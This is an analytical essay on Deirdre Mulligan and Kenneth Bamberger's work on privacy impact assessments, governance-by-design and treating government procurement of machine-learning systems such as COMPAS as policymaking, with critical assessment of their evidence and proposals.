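# Deirdre Mulligan's arguments for technical expertise and public process inside government

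## Early work on privacy offices and regulation through design, to 2018

Deirdre K. Mulligan, a lawyer and professor at the School of Information of the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to protect values such as privacy, fairness and free expression in computer systems. Much of her writing, often with the Berkeley law professor Kenneth Bamberger, concerns the systems that governments build, buy or regulate. When an agency acquires a data system, someone must decide what it will record, who can read the records and which kinds of error it will tend to make. Mulligan argues that these decisions are public policy, so agencies need technical experts on their own staff and a process that the public can see and influence.

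Mulligan has a bachelor's degree from Smith College and a law degree from Georgetown, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Deirdre K. Mulligan*. In an interview with the computing society ACM (2024), she traced her interest in technology to the early 1990s, when she was an intern at the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office. There she came to see the design of technology, as well as its regulation, as a tool for protecting civil liberties. Shortly after law school, she helped found the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group that worked closely with computer scientists and engineers from the start. At Berkeley, she was the first director of the law school's technology clinic before she moved to the School of Information. She later took leave for a senior technology post in the Biden White House.

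### How agencies make policy and how they buy things

Congress usually writes statutes in broad terms and leaves the detail to agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the procedure for issuing a binding rule, which lawyers call notice and comment. The agency has its expert staff study the problem, publishes a proposal, invites written comments from anyone, and then publishes the final rule with its reasons. People whom the rule affects can challenge it in court. Judges decide whether the rule is "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means checking that the agency considered the important factors and gave an explanation that fits the evidence, not whether they would have written the same rule. *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, in The Regulatory Review, describes this as administrative law's demand for a transparent reasoning process.

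Buying a computer system works differently. The agency writes down its requirements, invites offers, compares them on matters such as price and the supplier's ability to deliver, and signs a contract. Procurement law is meant to secure fair competition among suppliers and good value for taxpayers, and the outsiders best placed to object are losing bidders. The 1946 Act exempts public contracts from notice and comment. Bamberger and Mulligan observed in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008) that agencies often treat the purchase of an information system as a management matter. Unless the agency publishes a privacy assessment beforehand, the public cannot take part until the system is in use.

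One of their examples of a policy choice within a technical one is how to tune an identification system. Its designers can set it to produce more false matches or more missed ones. If officials use the system to clean up a voter roll, that setting affects how many eligible voters lose their registration.

### The passport chip and the border form

Congress had tried to address part of this problem with the E-Government Act of 2002, which required agencies to write a privacy impact assessment before developing or buying technology that handles identifiable personal information. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to cover the threats to privacy, the alternatives, the ways to reduce each risk, the reasons for the final design, and any changes they had made as a result of the assessment. Agencies had to publish the assessment where "practicable", but they did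 not have to consult outsiders while writing it. In 2006, a federal court refused to order the release of draft assessments for an airline passenger screening system.

Agencies complied unevenly. They reported to OMB that 16 percent of the systems that needed an assessment had no complete or current one. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the figure was 76 percent. The State Department reported assessments for 151 percent of its covered systems, partly because of a confusion over terms.

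Bamberger and Mulligan wanted to know why the same legal duty produced such different behavior, so they compared two programs that both used radio frequency identification (RFID) chips, which a device can scan from a distance.

The State Department planned to put a wireless RFID chip in US passports, holding the bearer's photograph and the information printed on the data page. Its seven-paragraph privacy assessment did not mention RFID and identified no risks. In the proposed rule of February 2005, the department dismissed encryption, arguing that the chip held only what anyone could read on the page. But the bearer has to open the passport to show the page, while a stranger can read the chip through a coat pocket. Internal documents show officials discussing this danger, known as skimming, in January 2003, but they ordered tests only in February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment.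 After public criticism, the department added shielding to the passport cover, a code to lock the chip, and encryption of the transmission. The program started a year late, and nobody reconsidered whether passports should use a wireless chip at all.

DHS planned to put RFID tags in the arrival and departure form that foreign visitors carry, as part of a border program called US-VISIT. Each tag would hold only a number pointing to a record in a government database. The department's two assessments were eight and thirty-three pages long (the article's introduction gives the total as forty-eight). They described the system's architecture and data flows, and set out threats and countermeasures in charts. The department's privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, and later assessments and the design reflected some of their concerns.

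Bamberger and Mulligan offered three explanations. The most developed was the standing of the privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly. Congress had created her post by statute, the first of its kind in the federal government, and she reported directly to the secretary, Tom Ridge. She took her duty to report to Congress to mean that neither the department nor the White House could edit what she said beforehand, and she mostly succeeded in defending that interpretation. At the State Department, an assistant secretary with many other responsibilities was in charge of privacy, and that post was vacant for more than a year after May 2005.

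Bamberger and Mulligan also pointed to Kelly's staff. She hired lawyers, technologists and people who knew how government programs run, and placed privacy officers inside the operating divisions, including one for US-VISIT. These people could spot a policy tradeoff in a technical option and propose an alternative while there was still time. The last explanation was outside scrutiny. Kelly persuaded Ridge to set up an advisory committee of privacy and security experts, nearly all from business and universities, which met quarterly and set its own agenda. Here Bamberger and Mulligan drew on psychological research finding that people who must justify a decision to an audience whose views they do not know in advance tend to anticipate objections and revise their first impressions.

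The two cases are enough to refute the hope that requiring agencies to write privacy assessments would by itself force them to think about privacy, and the government-wide figures support the same conclusion. The cases do not show which of the three explanations accounts for the difference between the agencies, since DHS had all three advantages and State had none. The paper calls its lessons tentative, and some of the evidence in its footnotes complicates its account. The US-VISIT assessments it cites both date from 2004, but DHS announced the advisory committee's first members in February 2005. The committee may have influenced the program later, but it can hardly explain the quality of those assessments.

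The comparison also depends on DHS having been freer of ordinary political oversight than it was. In December 2003 Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the E-Government Act, publicly accused the department of violating the assessment requirement over US-VISIT, and the first assessment was out by early February. Route Fifty's *Serious about privacy* (2004) listed US-VISIT among several prominent projects whose privacy reviews had been repeatedly reworked, at a time when OMB was collecting good examples for the next budget round. Another project on that list belonged to the Interior Department, although Congress had created the first statutory privacy officer for DHS. Pressure from a senator or a budget office could account for some of what Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to Kelly.

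The sources are also rather close to the subject. Kelly gave the authors an interview, and the praise they quote for the first assessment comes from CDT, which Mulligan helped found. One of the authors had a records request pending with the State Department.

Later evidence supports the contrast between the departments but may change the explanation for it. In testimony to the Senate, CDT (2008) put DHS assessments at 25 to 35 pages and most State Department ones at one or two. By then Kelly had left, her post had been vacant for ten months, and a less assertive successor held it. If DHS kept producing long assessments after she left, trained staff and established routines may matter more than the article's emphasis on her personal standing suggests, though length is a crude measure. That same year, employees of State Department contractors looked into the passport files of three presidential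 candidates. Nextgov's *No Hearings on Privacy Assessments?* (2008) cited a CDT official who connected the episode with the lax way many agencies prepared their assessments.

DHS dropped the radio tags in 2007. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy process contributed greatly to that decision by forcing a hard look at what the program was for. The department said it dropped the tags because they could not do their job. Congress's audit office had found that the technology could not establish that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered.

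The authors based their recommendations on their reading of the cases. They wanted Congress to write the independence of privacy officers into law, with direct reporting both to the head of the agency and to Congress. They also called for outside oversight with real technical competence, and for agencies to spread privacy experts through their working units while keeping a strong central office. They conceded that these aims conflict, since an officer who polices a team from outside is less likely to win its cooperation. Their precedent for the value of oversight was the environmental impact statement, on which Congress had roughly modeled the privacy assessment. Many agencies resisted that requirement in the early 1970s, and accepted it after a White House council issued detailed guidelines and courts began to halt projects. No one had yet taken a privacy assessment to court when the article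 appeared. In January 2024, OMB was still asking how to make the assessments more effective, and its stated concerns now included artificial intelligence, as EPIC (2024), a privacy group, noted in its reply.

### Regulating through design

The 2008 article dealt with technology that agencies acquire for their own use. Mulligan and Bamberger then turned to technology that regulates the public. They built on an idea that the legal scholars Joel Reidenberg and Lawrence Lessig had made familiar in the late 1990s, that software regulates conduct much as law does. *Architectural Regulation and Social Norms*, by Tien, repeats Lessig's example of encryption software, which restrains eavesdropping without the need for police. Governments noticed that they could regulate through technology in this way. In the mid-1990s Congress required telephone networks to give law enforcement access to certain user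 information. In *Public Law Norms for "Governance-by-Design"* (2018), Bamberger and Mulligan describe this requirement as the first experiment in "surveillance by design".

Mulligan and Bamberger use the name "governance-by-design" for the purposeful use of technology to embed values such as privacy, security or copyright protection. In *Saving Governance-By-Design* (2018), they argue that it is becoming a central way of making policy and that US institutions are badly equipped for it.

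Mulligan and Bamberger (2016) had examined an example of this difficulty two years earlier, in *Public Values, Private Infrastructure and the Internet of Things*. In July 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over a wireless connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled more than 1.4 million vehicles. That September, it emerged that General Motors had been quietly repairing millions of its own cars with over-the-air software updates, five years after computer scientists had found the flaws. Mulligan and Bamberger want regulators to encourage remote updating, but its effects depend on how the update channel is designed. Accepting only code that the manufacturer has approved keeps out attackers, but it may also keep out independent garages, which would make repairs more expensive and strengthen the manufacturer's hold on the market. A channel that reports back on the state of the car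 also raises a privacy question.

Mulligan and Bamberger accept that the engineers who write the code will work for the car companies, because only they know the systems well enough. They object to letting the same engineers, guided by the firm's incentives, decide what "security" means and how much privacy or competition may be given up for it. They want public agencies, security experts and industry to settle those goals in an open process before the design is fixed, and they found that the sector lacked the security expertise to do this well. They called conflicts over such decisions "design wars". Another was the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple write software that would bypass security features on a dead attacker's iPhone. Granick described the order in *Who Sets the Rules of the Privacy and Security Game?* while Apple was preparing to contest it.

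*Saving Governance-By-Design* identifies four recurring failures and proposes four rules, which match them closely.

*Design with modesty and restraint.* Technical fixes tend to overreach, because a rule in code applies everywhere and cannot weigh circumstances as an official or a judge can. Where a value is in dispute, the authors want designers to choose a default that people can change and avoid "baking in" one outcome. The car case suggests a limit to this advice, because an owner who can switch off security updates creates a hazard for other drivers.

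*Privilege human and public rights.* Designers and regulators often pursue one value, such as copyright protection or police access, and neglect others, especially broad human rights. This rule is in slight tension with the authors' faith in public debate, because it ranks some values before the debate begins.

The authors recommend giving regulators the right tools, which include broad authority as well as technical expertise. An agency with a narrow mission tends to see only its own part of the problem, and an agency without engineers depends on the companies it regulates to explain what is possible. They also suggest that several congressional committees shape any bill of this kind, so that one committee's blind spots do not become law. This would slow legislation and give organized interests more points at which they could stop it.

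*Maintain the publicness of policymaking.* Companies and standards bodies make many of these decisions in private, or present them as technical necessities. Once the product ships, people mistake the choice for a fact about how the technology works, and they have no obvious moment to object. In the passport case, the State Department's public documents referred readers to an international aviation body's standards instead of giving the chip's exact specifications, so people had to do a good deal of technical research before they could comment usefully on the proposal.

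These remedies look feasible for the passport chip and the car update because a competent engineer with access to the specification can find the choice that matters, such as whether the data is encrypted, and describe the alternative. This is harder with machine learning. Such a system takes its working rules from patterns in data, so even an agency with good engineers may be unable to tell from the design what policy it contains. The system can also take over judgments that officials used to make, using a logic that "bears no resemblance" to an agency's own reasoning, according to an abstract that the University of Chicago posted for Mulligan's 2021 talk *Procurement as Policy*. The 2018 article also defines governance-by-design as purposeful, but an agency that buys a scoring tool to save its staff time may have no intention of regulating anyone. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) took up this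 situation next in *Procurement as Policy*, arguing that buying such a system is itself making policy.

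## The 2019 argument that buying machine learning is making policy

Mulligan and Bamberger begin *Procurement as Policy* with the criminal case *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge's file included scores from COMPAS, a tool designed by the company Northpointe to estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime.

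Northpointe treats its COMPAS formula as a trade secret, and the two sides in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* could not agree on how it used gender. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Loomis contended that COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor. The state replied that men and women got the same assessment, and that the corrections department then compared each person with a reference group of the same gender. Because men reoffend more often on average, counting gender as a risk factor would tend to raise a man's score, while comparing him only with other men would tend to lower it.

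The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not determine which account was right. It held in 2016 that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the court's ruling on secrecy means that a defendant can challenge the resulting scores but not how the algorithm calculates risk.

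Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, conceded that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional question. He nevertheless advised against taking this case, because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". The Court declined to hear it in June 2017. (The Regulatory Review attributes the concession to Wisconsin, but it came from the federal government.)

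Mulligan and Bamberger call the implications of that concession shocking. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and they found no record that officials considered gender when choosing it. They infer that the state left the decision about gender to Northpointe. That is plausible, though a missing record does not prove it. The department had at least considered how the scores should be used, because it warned in its report on Loomis that they should not determine whether an offender goes to prison.

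Mulligan and Bamberger criticize what they call the procurement mindset, in which officials treat a machine-learning system as a purchase to be judged on things like price and fair bidding. Officials often see the system as a new way to do an existing job. They also know that the vendor will keep the code secret and that few of their staff could assess it. Some believe that the choices inside it are not policy in the legal sense. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for instance, described its predictive modeling as "internal enforcement policy" that needed no public feedback during development. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to adopt a policymaking mindset instead, treating these choices as policy that needs expertise, reasons and public involvement.

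### Five design choices

Mulligan and Bamberger argue that designing a machine learning system involves policy choices: what it optimizes, which variable it predicts, what type of model it uses, what data it is trained on, and how people work with its output.

Their example of optimization is a system the Department of Agriculture used to look for fraud in food stamp transactions. In 2002 the department disqualified several shops that served mostly Muslim East African families. It cited large purchases made minutes apart, even-dollar totals, and households that made several unusually large purchases in a month. A Seattle reporter found ordinary explanations. Women shopped in groups of two or three, families without transport bought a lot at once, and customers bought halal meat in bulk, sometimes a whole goat, ordering it by the dollar instead of the pound. A system that optimizes over all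 shoppers can mistake a small group's habits for fraud, so someone has to decide whether to build one model for everyone or several. A good engineer who didn't know how these families shopped could easily have missed the problem.

The choice of target variable matters because agencies often cannot observe what they want to predict. No agency can identify everyone who commits a crime after release, so designers of risk tools use re-arrest as a substitute. Police have historically scrutinized communities of color more heavily, and a tool that predicts arrests reproduces that pattern. The 2019 paper cites a 2007 study for California's corrections department, which found little evidence that COMPAS measured what it was meant to measure. The Wisconsin opinion, as FindLaw reproduces it, also cites the department's 2010 study, which called COMPAS reliable and found that its general recidivism scale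 met the conventional standard, though its violence scale did not. The later study weakens the case against COMPAS's accuracy but does not answer the objection to using arrests, because a test that counts arrests as the outcome cannot detect the bias in them.

Mulligan and Bamberger illustrate the choice of model with PredPol, a program that dozens of police departments adopted to predict where crime will happen. Its designers borrowed a model from earthquake science. PredPol divides crimes into background events and aftershocks, with aftershocks becoming rarer as time and distance increase. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that crime follows this pattern, and point out that people report some crimes less than others. But they present no test of PredPol's forecasts, and a borrowed model can predict well even if the original reasons for using it don't apply to the new subject. Which model forecasts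 best is largely a factual question, so I find this the weakest of the five examples.

Mulligan and Bamberger return to COMPAS when they discuss training data. The California data left out eight groups of inmates with potentially greater needs, including people with mental health classifications, and relied heavily on what offenders said about themselves. Northpointe's manual also divides its comparison groups by gender. The Wisconsin court accepted accuracy as a good enough reason for using gender. Mulligan and Bamberger disagree, because the US Supreme Court has refused to accept loose statistical generalizations about men and women as a justification for unequal treatment under the equal protection clause. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court did not have to decide that point.

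The last choice concerns how staff use the output. Amazon set the default confidence threshold of its face-matching service, Rekognition, at 80 percent, although its documentation recommended 99 percent or more for many police uses. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union left the default in place, the service falsely matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. A police force that never changes the setting has, in effect, adopted Amazon's default as its policy on false matches. Rules for staff can have a similar effect. If judges must explain on the record why they depart from a risk score, departing from it takes them more time and exposes them to blame.

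A hypothetical example shows why setting a threshold is a value choice. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants will miss their court date, and a court can choose between two thresholds on the same risk score.

| | Looser cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Absences caught | 150 | 100 |
| False alarms | 150 | 50 |
| Absences missed | 50 | 100 |

Moving to the stricter cutoff spares 100 people a false alarm but misses 50 more absences. It is an improvement only if missing an absence does less than twice as much harm as a false alarm.

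Accuracy can't settle the choice between the two cutoffs, because counting correct answers treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is itself a value judgment. The stricter cutoff classifies 850 people correctly and the looser one 800, but a tool that flagged nobody would also get 800 right, and no court would buy it. Better data could improve the choices available, but no technical fact can determine how many needless detentions are justified to prevent one missed hearing.

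### The legal argument

Mulligan and Bamberger want a policy process for only some of the software that agencies use. They exclude systems that mainly support an agency's internal operations, such as network security or supply management. To identify the systems that need the process, they use two triggers from cases about rules that agencies had issued informally.

One trigger is a choice that limits what the agency can decide later. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the board had issued parole guidelines without public comment. The first set listed nine categories of factors without a formula, but the appeals court held that the list would still narrow officials' attention to those factors. A later table set how many months a prisoner should serve, based on the severity of the offense and a score that staff computed mechanically. The court held that the public should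 have had a chance to comment on both. In 1987 the same court reached a similar result on food contaminant limits that the Food and Drug Administration had called nonbinding. The line between "medium" and "high" in a risk tool works much like the parole table.

The other trigger is a value choice between methods of implementation. A federal regulation required "appropriate" fencing for dangerous animals, and an internal Agriculture Department memorandum required the fence to be eight feet high. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), Judge Richard Posner held that the department had made a new rule, not merely interpreted the old one, because the number could not be derived from the word "appropriate." *Procurement as Policy* applies the same reasoning to Rekognition's threshold and to the choice between mathematical definitions of fairness. Its final test combines the triggers,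 requiring a reasoned decision when a design removes an agency's later discretion, especially through numbers or methods that neither the statute nor science dictates.

COMPAS is a harder case than the parole table because Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 percent of cases and encouraged them to override it. The trial judge also said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Mulligan and Bamberger can point to the first set of parole guidelines, which constrained officials only by directing their attention, and to research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But they also cite the sociologist Angèle Christin, who found probation officers adjusting the criteria until they got the score they thought a defendant deserved, so finding out whether a tool removes discretion requires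 watching people use it.

Once the test applies, the agency must use expertise to understand what the system optimizes, how its designers chose and treated the data, what the model assumes, and how staff will interact with it. It must then give reasons that connect its choices to the evidence and the statute. Courts already require this when agencies rely on models to support a rule. In 2007 an appeals court faulted truck-safety regulators for not disclosing the method behind a model of driver fatigue. In 1990 the same court sent back a decision on carbon monoxide monitors in mines because the agency had analyzed missed alarms but not false alarms.

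Machine learning makes such reasons hard to give. In the older automated systems that the legal scholar Danielle Citron criticized in 2008, programmers turned policy into explicit rules, though they could get the policy wrong. A machine-learning system derives its rule from past records, and that rule can match officials' decisions without reflecting their reasons. Even with software that explains how an input produced an output, the agency still has to justify its choice of target, data and cutoff. The rule may also change as the system learns from new cases, after the agency has given its reasons.

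*Loomis* is a poor example of this difficulty. Mulligan and Bamberger acknowledge in a footnote that criminal justice risk tools are often simple statistical formulas. The courts could not learn how COMPAS used gender because Northpointe kept it secret, and Wisconsin could have dealt with that by refusing to buy the tool without disclosure. Requiring disclosure would help much less with a complex model that its own developers cannot interpret.

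The agency must also meet a democratic requirement that Mulligan and Bamberger call political visibility, which means that the public and elected officials can see that a value choice is being made and respond to it. Publishing code is not enough if nobody can tell where the choice lies. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe answered that the tool was equally accurate for both groups and that ProPublica had not accounted for different rates of reoffending. Researchers later showed that the two standards of fairness are mathematically incompatible, though each is defensible. Somebody had to choose between them, but Northpointe's answer made that choice look like a question of correct statistics.

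### Whether existing law reaches purchases

Federal law largely exempts contracts and agency management from notice and comment, and the three cases behind the triggers all concerned whether an agency had to use such a procedure. Mulligan and Bamberger answer that courts look at an action's practical effect, whatever the agency calls it. They also use the cases only to identify which decisions need reasons. An agency could meet the "arbitrary and capricious" standard through several processes short of a full rulemaking.

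I think this is a fair reading of the cases, but none of the main ones involved a purchase. A challenger would first have to persuade a court that adopting the system was a "final" agency action with legal consequences, and "Procurement as Policy" cites no decision in which a court reached that conclusion about a machine-learning system.

The history they recount suggests that the law did not already require the process they want. In 1969 the Administrative Conference, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended ending the contracts exemption, but it remains in the statute. The Agriculture Department adopted a policy of following notice and comment anyway in 1971, but withdrew it in 2013. In 2010 the Taxpayer Advocate, an office within the IRS, sought the same review for policy embedded in software as for written instructions, but did not get it.

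The federal statute also binds only federal agencies. *Loomis* came from a state court that used a state department's tool, and PredPol's customers were mostly local police. The food stamp system is the only main example that was clearly federal from the start. States and cities can use the federal cases as a model, but their own law determines what their officials must do.

The article mainly proposes extending existing law. Under its proposal, reliance on a system "should be subject to legal challenge" when the record shows no deliberation. This would be a fairly small change for federal agencies, since courts already examine the models behind their rules. It would be a larger change for states, and larger still for sentencing judges, who are not agencies.

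### What buyers know about the systems

The diagnosis also rests on the factual claim that agencies usually know little about what they buy. The main evidence comes from *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), for which Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 public records requests in 23 states about six predictive programs. They almost never received enough to judge what policies the programs contained. Mulligan and Bamberger report that only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Usually, the documents indicated that the agency had no access to the algorithm or the model's design. Most governments had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve or how they would measure success.

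A refusal to release records is weak evidence of ignorance. Only one of sixteen courts gave any information about a risk tool, for example, but most claimed an exemption and may have known more than they released. The missing statements of purpose are stronger evidence, because an agency can write down what it wants a program to do without seeing the vendor's code. Still, Mulligan and Bamberger go too far when they conclude that "governments play no role in setting important policy", since Allegheny County evidently did play a role.

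More recent evidence comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), for which Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in technology departments, and each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers started with professional contacts in four cities and asked for introductions to others. The sample leans toward large cities and includes no vendors or residents. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves.

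Employees often did not know what to ask a vendor, and vendors did not volunteer basic information. One city bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk that it would give wrong answers. A privacy specialist said her department requested performance figures but could not tell whether they were good. Other vendors refused such requests, often citing intellectual property. The usual technology review covered things like security and compatibility, but seldom covered whether a system's predictions were valid.

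Johnson and colleagues also found that much AI never goes through the process that Mulligan and Bamberger criticize. Employees can buy cheap tools with a government purchasing card, because purchases below a set price need no competitive bidding. They can also use free services, accept donations, or "piggyback" on a contract another government has already negotiated. In *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) describe how Palantir donated predictive policing software to New Orleans. Because the software was free, the deal did not trigger the usual council debate, and council members did not know the partnership existed. Vendors also add AI features to products a city already has under contract.

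The researchers conclude that governments acquire most AI in these ways. Nineteen interviews cannot establish that this is true of most AI, but they do reveal a gap in the 2019 argument. If the duty to deliberate begins with a formal purchase, it would not cover a free chatbot or a donated policing tool, even if staff used it to make decisions about residents.

In some cities, the purchasing system was the best safeguard. One employee was fairly confident she would catch any AI system because her city sent acquisitions through a central procurement system. Another city made an AI review a condition of approval, and the official in charge refused a purchase when the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". Reviewers elsewhere could not refuse purchases, and many that failed their city's standards went ahead.

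## The 2019 proposals for expertise, public involvement and contestable design

In the last part of *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger start their remedies with technical help for the agency. A city employee who cannot tell whether a vendor's error rates are good needs an expert before she needs a public hearing. They then turn to public involvement and finally to the design of the software.

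### Experts on call

Several governments were already experimenting. New York City had appointed a task force of officials and outside experts to recommend how it should review its automated decision systems. In April 2019 two members told the city council that the city had not yet identified any of these systems to them. They had also been drafting a standard card of questions for developers, until the city made them drop it. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission made more progress on a tool for predicting reoffending. It did its own research, held workshops with academics and commissioned an independent evaluation.

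The most developed case was the national network that allocates donated organs. Specialist committees work out the policy for each organ, the network publishes the factors and their weights, and the health secretary must approve a policy before anyone can enforce it.

Mulligan and Bamberger think such efforts help but are fragmentary, costly and slow. Most serve a single program, so the next agency has to start from nothing. People in the organ network saw from the beginning that allocation was both technical and political, but many agencies start without that understanding. Elsewhere, software is replacing judgments that staff learned through training and practice and never wrote down as rules.

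The authors take two federal teams from the Obama years as a model for something more systematic. The US Digital Service (USDS), in the Executive Office of the President, brought in engineers, designers and product managers from outside government for limited "tours". 18F, a unit of the General Services Administration, lent similar teams to other agencies. The two teams also produced guidance that any agency could use, including shared web design standards and a handbook on running digital projects within procurement rules.

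An agency that wanted a fraud model would get a standard set of questions from such a body, and could then borrow an engineer to review the vendor's answers. Mulligan and Bamberger suggest drawing the questions partly from existing law. Federal credit rules let a lender use age as a predictor only if its scoring system is based on data from comparable recent applicants, passes accepted statistical tests and is periodically retested. Under employment guidelines from 1978, an employer choosing between two about equally valid selection tests should use the one shown to have less adverse impact on protected groups. Questions like these would have revealed that Wisconsin was using COMPAS without first validating it on the state's own population.

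The alternative is to give every agency a full technical staff. The article does not estimate what either arrangement would cost. In-house technologists know the program and stay after the launch, but hiring them everywhere means paying specialist salaries even in agencies that buy a predictive system once every few years. A central team spreads scarce people across many projects and applies lessons from one to the next, but agencies may have to wait for it, and it leaves when the project ends. Its departure is a real drawback for machine learning because, as the article argues, a system continues to make policy while it is in use. A president can also easily close a central office, as the Trump administration did with 18F in 2025.

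An engineer on loan would also not know much about the agency's public. She might suspect that a fraud model misreads small groups of shoppers, but somebody else would have to tell her about families who buy a whole goat. Mulligan and Bamberger expect agencies to supply this knowledge, and they criticize Oakland and Santa Clara for requiring impact assessments without requiring new staff to do them. To make this work, each agency would probably need a few permanent technologists supported by a central team, which is close to what Bamberger and Mulligan recommended for privacy in 2008. They do not say in the 2019 article how many people an agency would need to keep.

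The evidence that USDS and 18F could do this job is indirect, because the work the authors praise consists of things like web standards and procurement guidance, not predictive systems. The authors also suggest that New York's task force moved slowly partly because it covered algorithms of every kind instead of focusing on one field and involving that field's experts. A government-wide body could have the same trouble, although a team that comes to help with a project is less threatening than one that comes to review it. The organ network, their best example, centralizes expertise for only one field.

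### Showing the public what there is to decide

Once an agency has experts, it can write an algorithmic impact assessment, which is similar to the privacy assessments that agencies already write but covers predictive systems. Mulligan and Bamberger give no template, but most of the assessment would cover the design choices that they want agencies to justify. For each choice, the agency would describe the alternatives and give its reasons.

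An agency would have to start its assessment before signing a contract, while it can still ask for something different. It would also have to reopen the assessment when the model learns from new cases or someone changes an important setting, because Mulligan argues that policy choices are made in configuration and use as well as in design.

An assessment makes officials examine questions outside their usual mission, but it does not oblige the agency to choose any particular design. If published, it also gives experts and lay readers a common document to argue over, including about which questions are technical. The authors regret that the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that would have required companies to assess their systems, did not require them to publish the results.

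People also need to know that such choices exist before they can object to them. Mulligan and Bamberger point to reports like the Obama White House's on big data and artificial intelligence, which explained in plain language how training data can introduce bias. They call this agenda-setting, though it is a modest form because officials choose the topics and the public learns from the reports what to ask.

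Involving people in a decision about a particular system is harder. Vendors' contracts can restrict testing, and some companies want even their training materials kept secret, so the agency first has to secure the right for experts it chooses to examine the system and experiment with it. People then need something concrete to respond to, such as the working prototype that 18F built for public comment when it helped carry out a 2014 law on federal spending data. For machine learning, the 2019 proposals include simulations such as Google's What-If Tool, which lets a user change a data point or a fairness standard and see how the results change.

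Many civic groups have no technical staff, so the authors also want government to provide experts who will discuss systems and assessments at public meetings. They draw on the Federal Trade Commission's earlier work on online privacy. The commission studied what websites did with personal information, publicized the findings and held forums. New advocacy groups formed to take part.

### Software that staff can argue with

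The last remedy, contestable design, is a way of building systems that exposes the value choices in them and lets people question and change those choices during use. An appeal, by contrast, happens outside the system, usually after the decision, and an explanation is typically one fixed message. Mulligan and Bamberger want disagreement to be part of a system's ordinary operation, and they give contestable design three aims.

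One proposal is to expose the values built into a system. HunchLab, a predictive policing program, lets each community decide how much more serious to rate a murder than a burglary, and how much patrols can deter each kind of crime. Amazon could similarly remove Rekognition's default confidence threshold and make police choose one during setup.

The 2019 proposals include designing systems to trigger human engagement. Radiologists who used software to screen mammograms looked closely at the films it marked as suspicious and caught many of its false alarms. They seldom looked hard at films it marked as normal, so they missed nearly all the cancers that it missed. Catching false alarms had also given them the impression that the software was overcautious. As a countermeasure, researchers in aviation tested handing an automated task back to a person at intervals, and people paid better attention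 when the machine took over again.

One of the 2019 proposals is to design software that promotes argument about social and political values. Where definitions of fairness conflict, the software would allow different choices in different contexts. For example, an agency could use it to compare results under several fairness standards, and staff could record in it why they think a result is wrong.

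The authors say that, as legal scholars, they are reluctant to prescribe general design choices, and they present their list as a research agenda. Much of the evidence comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where there is usually a right answer to check against, but there is no right answer for how to weigh burglary against murder.

Contestable design also mostly serves agency staff. A probation officer could question a score from inside the system, but the defendant could not. Adjustable settings can also undermine the rest of the proposal. They would make manipulation easier for the probation officers who changed the criteria until they got the score they wanted. If every office can move the cutoff, the public may have debated a cutoff that is no longer in use. The article does not say who may change which setting. An agency could let any employee record a disagreement but allow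 changes to the cutoff only through a decision that reopens the assessment.

The hypothetical court choosing whether to flag 150 or 300 of 1,000 defendants shows how the remedies would work together. A visiting expert would point out that the choice affects only the 150 people between the two cutoffs, of whom 50 will miss their court date and 100 will appear. The published assessment would include those numbers and the court's reasons for its choice. At a public meeting, residents might say that losing a job over a few days in jail is worse than a missed hearing. They might also ask why the court doesn't just send text message reminders instead of choosing between cutoffs.

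For someone in the middle group, the judge's screen would show that two out of three people with similar scores came to court, instead of just labeling them "high risk". The system would also send the judge some cases without a score, because under the stricter cutoff 100 of the 850 people it doesn't flag will miss their hearing.

### The cost of more procedure

All of this takes time, and American agencies already have many procedures to follow. Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, argues that lawyers have lost sight of the drawbacks of procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act originally required little of agencies making rules. From the 1960s on, courts required agencies to disclose their evidence and answer all important comments, while Congress and presidents added reviews of costs, paperwork and effects on small business. Each addition had a decent rationale, but together they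 can stop an agency from acting.

Bagley also argues that procedure favors some parties over others, because stricter court review helps whoever has most to lose from government action. He grants that procedures have benefits and calls the choice among them an optimization problem that lawyers have been solving without good evidence about what most procedures do.

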